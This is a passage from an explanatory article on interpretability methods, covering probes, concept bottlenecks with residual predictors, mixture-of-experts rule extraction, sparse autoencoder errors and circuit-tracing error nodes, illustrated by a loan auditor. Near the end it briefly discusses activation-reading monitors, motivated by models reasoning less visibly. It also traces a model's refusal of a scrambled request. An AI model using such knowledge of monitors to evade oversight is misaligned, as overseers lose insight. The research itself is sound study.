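Laubrock also fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and 1,994 news articles correctly labelled as human or AI. The model's answers then had a d′ of 4.28 on new articles of the same kind, but −0.58 on the chats. A probe that Laubrock had fitted to news articles in the base model, before fine-tuning, also ranked the chats the wrong way round. Across individual chats, the probe's scores correlated at 0.68 with the fine-tuned model's answers, compared with 0.04 when the training labels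 were random. So the training seems to have made the answers follow information that the base model already encoded, even where it was misleading. The experiment does not explain the original decline, because training on the ordinary conversations alone did not reproduce it.

### Choosing between the methods

The loan auditor's probe may find that the lender's system represents the applicant's sex. If the form never states sex and the system infers it from a dozen other entries, she can't find out whether the system uses it by comparing applications that differ only in sex. She would have to change the system's activations and measure how the scores change, using random changes of the same size as a control.

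| Method | Access needed | Question answered | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | Cases and the judge's outputs | Which cues do the answers follow? | Taking a cue's weight as proof that the judge uses that cue |
| Probe | Activations, and cases whose property is known | What can a simple model decode from the judge's internal state? | Assuming that the answers use whatever the probe can decode |
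| Intervention on activations | Permission to change the activations and rerun the judge | Do the answers change when this part of the internal state changes? | Crediting the target with effects of correlated information or of an unnatural internal state |

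## Interpretability methods that leave a residual inside the network

A probe reads only one property from a network's activations. Other methods are meant to account for everything a network computes at some stage. They split it into a part people can read and a remainder, much as the loan auditor splits each score into her formula's prediction and a residual.

| Method | Readable part | What is left over |
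|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck with a residual | A weighted sum of named concepts | A second predictor that uses all the activations |
| Route, Interpret, Repeat | Logical rules for the cases they cover | The cases that no set of rules covers |
| Sparse autoencoder | A few active features for each token | An error vector |
| Circuit tracing | A graph of linked features | Error nodes |

### Concept bottlenecks

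*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes networks that first predict concepts chosen by people, then predict the answer from those concepts alone. A network that identifies birds might estimate wing shape and eye colour before it names a species. A user can correct a wrongly predicted concept, and the answer changes accordingly. Probing an ordinary network for the same concepts does not allow this, because nobody knows how to alter the activations so that only one concept changes.

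These networks need training images labelled with every concept, and they are often less accurate than unrestricted ones. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) instead start with a trained network. For each concept, they take 50 pairs of images, one with the concept and one without, and find the direction in the network's activations that best separates the two groups. An image's position along that direction is its score for the concept. A linear model, g, then predicts the label from the concept scores.

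If the concepts leave out something that the task requires, Yuksekgonul and colleagues freeze g and add a residual predictor, r:

prediction = g(concept scores) + r(all the activations)

| Task | Original network | Concepts only | Concepts and residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kinds of everyday image, 170 concepts | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 |
| 200 bird species, 112 concepts | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 |
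| Skin lesions, 8 concepts (AUC) | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| Skin lesions from another source, 8 concepts (AUC) | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

We can learn little about the concepts from the last column. Each concept score is a weighted sum of activations, g is a weighted sum of those scores, and r is another weighted sum of the same activations. The whole prediction is therefore a single weighted sum of activations, and training could in principle make r compensate for any weights in g, even random ones. For the everyday images, the "original network" was itself a linear classifier on these activations, so r was almost bound to recover most of its accuracy.

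The hybrid may also make different mistakes from the original network, because Yuksekgonul and colleagues fit both parts to the true labels (the criterion) rather than to the network's answers. Matching the network's accuracy therefore doesn't show fidelity to it.

They examined how r affects the predictions and report that it corrects wrong answers and leaves confident ones alone, but they warn that it may dominate when the concepts are insufficient. For the everyday images, r raised accuracy from 0.520 to 0.680, so it must have changed the answer in at least 16 percent of cases. Their analysis shows which answers r changes, but not what information it uses.

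An editing experiment partly shows what r retains. In one scenario, every training picture of a table contained a dog, but no test picture of a table did. The researchers set the weight of "dog" to zero for the class "table" and rescaled the other weights. Over ten such scenarios, these edits raised accuracy by 9.3 percentage points in the concepts-only model and 5.8 points in the hybrid, where r could still respond to the dog. The difference nearly disappeared in a second experiment, where 30 volunteers chose which concepts to delete and accuracy rose by 9.9 points in the concepts-only model and 9.4 in the hybrid.

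Later work found the same weakness. In *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), adding a residual predictor slightly improved predictions but did not make users' corrections to concepts more effective. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes the residual as trading faithfulness to the bottleneck for performance.

The problem was still open in October 2026, when *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) called an unconstrained residual "inscrutable" and "leak-prone". Correcting a concept often leaves the residual variables unchanged, so they can still reflect the original mistake. The paper's model learns how the concepts and residual variables vary together, and updates both when a user corrects a concept. For example, if a concept and a residual variable correlate at 0.6 and a user raises the concept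 by two standard deviations, the model raises the expected value of the residual variable by 1.2 standard deviations. Corrections therefore extend to the residual variables, but these variables still have no names.

### Route, Interpret, Repeat

*Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2023) divides the cases, whereas a residual predictor adds something to every prediction. The method starts with a black-box image classifier and trains a selector together with an "expert", which is a set of logical rules about concepts. The selector decides which images the expert should handle, and the expert learns to imitate the black box on those images.

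Ghosh and colleagues then retrain the last few layers of the network to approximate the difference between the black box and the expert, concentrating on the images the expert did not cover. The retrained network becomes the new black box, and the process repeats. It stops when the experts together cover at least 90 percent of the images, or when the remaining network's accuracy falls below 70 percent.

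These are five of their seven results. The figures are accuracies for birds and animals and AUCs for the medical images.

| Images | Black box, all images | Experts, images they cover | Share covered | Experts and remaining network, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (convolutional network) | 0.88 | 0.86 | 90% | 0.84 |
| Birds (vision transformer) | 0.92 | 0.91 | 95% | 0.90 |
| Animals (vision transformer) | 0.99 | 0.97 | 94% | 0.94 |
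| Skin lesions | 0.96 | 0.95 | 90% | 0.92 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.91 | 0.87 | 98% | 0.86 |

The experts seem to lose only a point or two in most rows, but their scores are inflated because they exclude the images that the selector withheld. The last column is a fairer comparison with the black box. For the first bird classifier, accuracy drops from 88 to 84 percent, and the figures imply that the remaining network correctly classifies roughly two-thirds of the images it handles.

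Ghosh and colleagues ran the leftover images through the original black box, which also classified them poorly. These images therefore seem to be mostly hard cases, rather than cases that the black box can classify but the rules cannot.

However, the experts can disagree with the black box about images they cover. No later step corrects these disagreements, since the remaining network specializes in other images. The table doesn't show how common they are because it reports accuracy, not fidelity. An auditor who looked only at the uncovered images would miss them.

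The rules did expose one serious fault, a classifier's reliance on image backgrounds. The classifier, which distinguished waterbirds from landbirds, was right about 96 percent of waterbirds pictured on water but only 67 percent of those pictured on land. One expert's rule for a misclassified waterbird included the concept "forest". The researchers retrained the network to ignore backgrounds and extracted new experts, whose accuracy on the two groups differed by only two percentage points. The rule could include "forest" only because it was on the list of concepts. Otherwise, the effect of the background would have stayed in the residual or been attributed to a correlated concept, as the effect of age was in the lending example.

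### The error of a sparse autoencoder

Concept bottlenecks depend on somebody's list of concepts. A sparse autoencoder learns its own features from the activations, and researchers label them afterwards by looking at the text that activates them. For one token's list of activations, x, it gives

x = b + h<sub>1</sub>d<sub>1</sub> + … + h<sub>m</sub>d<sub>m</sub> + error

Each d is a fixed direction that represents one feature, each h is that feature's strength on this token, and b is a constant. There may be 16,000 or more features for a few thousand activations, but nearly all the h's are zero for any one token. Training minimizes the squared length of the error while limiting how many features are active, so it also trades fidelity against readability.

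Researchers can test the readable part by substituting it for x and running the later layers. Early results were discouraging. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually made a language model predict text about as badly as a model trained with less than a tenth of the computing power.

Wes Gurnee reported in the same year that these errors do more damage than random errors of the same length. If the errors were harmless noise, the damage should have been about equal. But *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) cites two follow-up studies in which the effect disappeared when the errors were compared with moving x along the difference between two real activations, rather than in a random direction. This is probably because real activations hardly vary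 in most random directions, so the later layers barely respond to changes in those directions. On this evidence, an autoencoder's error is about as harmful as any realistic change of the same size.

Engels and colleagues then audited the error much as the loan auditor audits her residuals, by regressing it on x. They did this for autoencoders trained on three language models, using 150,000 tokens for fitting and 97,000 for testing. The regression predicted 15 to 72 percent of the variance in the error vector, depending on the autoencoder. Another regression predicted 70 to 95 percent of the variance in the error's squared length.

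An ordinary least-squares surrogate would leave no linear pattern like this on the cases used to fit it. An autoencoder leaves one because the limit on active features prevents it from fitting x more closely. Engels and colleagues call the part that the regression predicts *linear error* and the rest *nonlinear error*. They suspect that the linear error contains more of the features that the autoencoder has not yet learned than the nonlinear error does.

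Several results support this, some only weakly. In the middle layers, larger autoencoders with the same number of active features had less linear error but about the same nonlinear error. If that continues, making autoencoders bigger will never remove all of the error. New autoencoders trained on each part of the error left 59 percent of the variance unexplained for the nonlinear part and 54 percent for the linear part, a rather small difference for two supposedly distinct kinds of error.

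The training text also affects the errors. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) repeated the analysis with autoencoders trained only on clinical text. Their errors were smaller and less linearly predictable than those of general-purpose autoencoders. This is consistent with the general-purpose autoencoders having lacked the capacity to represent more medical features.

In the experiment most useful for an audit, Engels and colleagues put each part of the error back into the network separately. Restoring each part undid a share of the damage roughly proportional to that part's size. The later layers therefore use the nonlinear error, even though it may be hard to interpret.

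An error of zero would not settle what the features are, either. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that, in a simple case, infinitely many autoencoders reconstruct the activations perfectly. Suppose x always lies along one direction, v, and u is a direction at right angles that x never uses. An autoencoder could have these two features:

d<sub>1</sub> = 0.5v + 0.866u

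d<sub>2</sub> = 0.5v − 0.866u

If x = 10v, then 10d<sub>1</sub> + 10d<sub>2</sub> reconstructs it exactly, because the u parts cancel. Other angles between the features also allow exact reconstruction. But if a researcher deletes d<sub>2</sub> to see what it does, 5v + 8.66u remains. The resulting error is as long as x, and most of it lies in a direction absent from x. The researcher might conclude that d<sub>2</sub> represents something important about u, even though the network's activations contain no u. Hoffman's two judges, one who adds and one who takes a square root, pose the same difficulty.

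### Replacement models and error nodes

An autoencoder describes the network's state at one point. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, tries to describe how one state leads to another. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. The researchers trained a *cross-layer transcoder* to reproduce the outputs of all the MLPs using sparse features. Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a *replacement model*.

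The best replacement for a small 18-layer model had 10 million features and chose the same next token as the original for 50 percent of test prompts. The test was hard because it included only prompts that the original had completed correctly with less than 80 percent confidence. The transcoder's average error in reproducing the MLP outputs was about 11.5 percent for the small model and 21.7 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

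Agreement on half the prompts is too little for studying the original. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore calculate the transcoder's errors, add them back, and hold the attention patterns fixed. The corrected replacement then reproduces the original's activations and outputs exactly. This match is guaranteed, just as 46 − 6 must equal applicant A's score of 40, so it is not evidence that the features describe the computation correctly.

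The researchers draw the result as a graph in which features influence one another and finally the output. The errors appear as *error nodes*, which affect other nodes but have no inputs, so the graph doesn't show what caused them. Two scores measure how much the graph depends on these nodes. The *completeness score* is the share of the important nodes' inputs that don't come from error nodes. It is unrelated to the completeness of economic models. The *replacement score* is stricter and counts only influence on the output that starts at the prompt rather than at an error node. For one example prompt, the completeness score was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61.

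These graphs are too large to read, so the researchers prune them. On a prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87. The score fell to 0.70 when the graph was cut to 55 nodes, and to 0.58 at 27 nodes. The pruned nodes count as error here, so the residual grows as the graph becomes easier to read.

In one example, a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, in scrambled spelling, for password-stealing software, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. They suggest that the transcoder works poorly on prompts unlike those it usually processes. This is awkward for auditors, who often care most about unusual inputs.

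*What is the functional role of SAE errors?* studied a circuit of autoencoder features that handles subject–verb agreement in Gemma 2 2B, and found that removing certain error nodes destroyed the circuit's performance. A commenter on the post asks whether the linear or the nonlinear part of the errors was responsible, and suggests that if it was only the nonlinear part, the result may reflect faults introduced by the autoencoder rather than meaningful features of the model.

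Some of the missing computation does not appear as error. Because the method holds attention patterns fixed, the graph cannot show why the model attended to one token instead of another. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer, "B", to a feature that responds to text following "(b)". The graph did not show how the model recognized 1945 as correct, because that step depends on attention. A graph can therefore have a high completeness score and still omit the main step.

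Ameisen and colleagues also altered features in both the original and the corrected replacement to check whether the two respond alike. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. They acknowledge that even a transcoder with no error on its training data could work by a different mechanism.

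### Where the search for a complete account stands

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into readable components. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that the team now concentrates more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as investigating why models misbehaved in particular incidents and developing monitors that read activations. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it out, so people who read only a model's answers and written reasoning may catch fewer problems. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, as Lewis Smith and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

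Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, are more optimistic about reading networks directly. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread its early evidence and that a network's own neurons can be understood without a second model to untangle them. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), reports that MLP neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely.

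If they are right, auditors could avoid reconstruction error by using neurons, which are the network's own parts, but would still have residuals to examine. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that the Goodfire researchers raised the model's prediction error by 2.9 percent when they removed the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations. The removed activations are one residual. Another arises when a neuron's description fails to predict when the neuron fires. Ameisen and colleagues had the same problem with a feature they first labelled as detecting sums that end in 5. It actually detected additions of a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

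### Behavioural and internal residuals

The loan auditor computes her residual from the system's final output, so no later step in the system depends on it. To find the residual's cause, she has to edit the application and resubmit it.

An internal error arises partway through the network, so later layers still act on it. Suppose the lender's system is a neural network, the auditor has its weights, and she has trained an autoencoder on one layer. When she replaces applicant A's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the score rises from 40 to 47. Adding the error back returns the score to 40, so omitting the error at that layer changes A's score by seven points. She can also add back only the linear part of the error to see how much of the change it reverses. The separate effects of the linear part and the rest need not add up to seven points, because the later layers are nonlinear.

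She can repeat this for every applicant and compare districts. If removing the error raises scores by six points in one district and doesn't change them elsewhere, the unread part of the activations probably contains whatever produces the penalty. The change in score expresses an error vector with thousands of entries as points on the lender's scale, which she can compare with her behavioural residual. As with activation patching, she needs a control, because the reconstruction may put the network into a state it would never normally reach.

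Her behavioural residual contains the six-point penalty because she did not record the district. The autoencoder may have learned a feature for the district, in which case its error contains none of the penalty. To detect the penalty there, she would have to find that feature among thousands and label it correctly. A small autoencoder error is therefore no evidence that the system treats everyone fairly.

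An advantage of internal errors is that they contain almost no random variation. Even when a language model's answers vary, its activations for a fixed prompt are essentially the same on every run, so the auditor does not need to average repeated runs.

The main drawback of these methods is that they require access to the network's internals. The tools that Anthropic released in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) work on popular open-weights models. A regulator or rejected applicant who sees only a closed system's scores can still fit a surrogate, but cannot remove the error from the network or restore it. Anthropic also says that the graphs its tools produce only partially reveal a model's steps.
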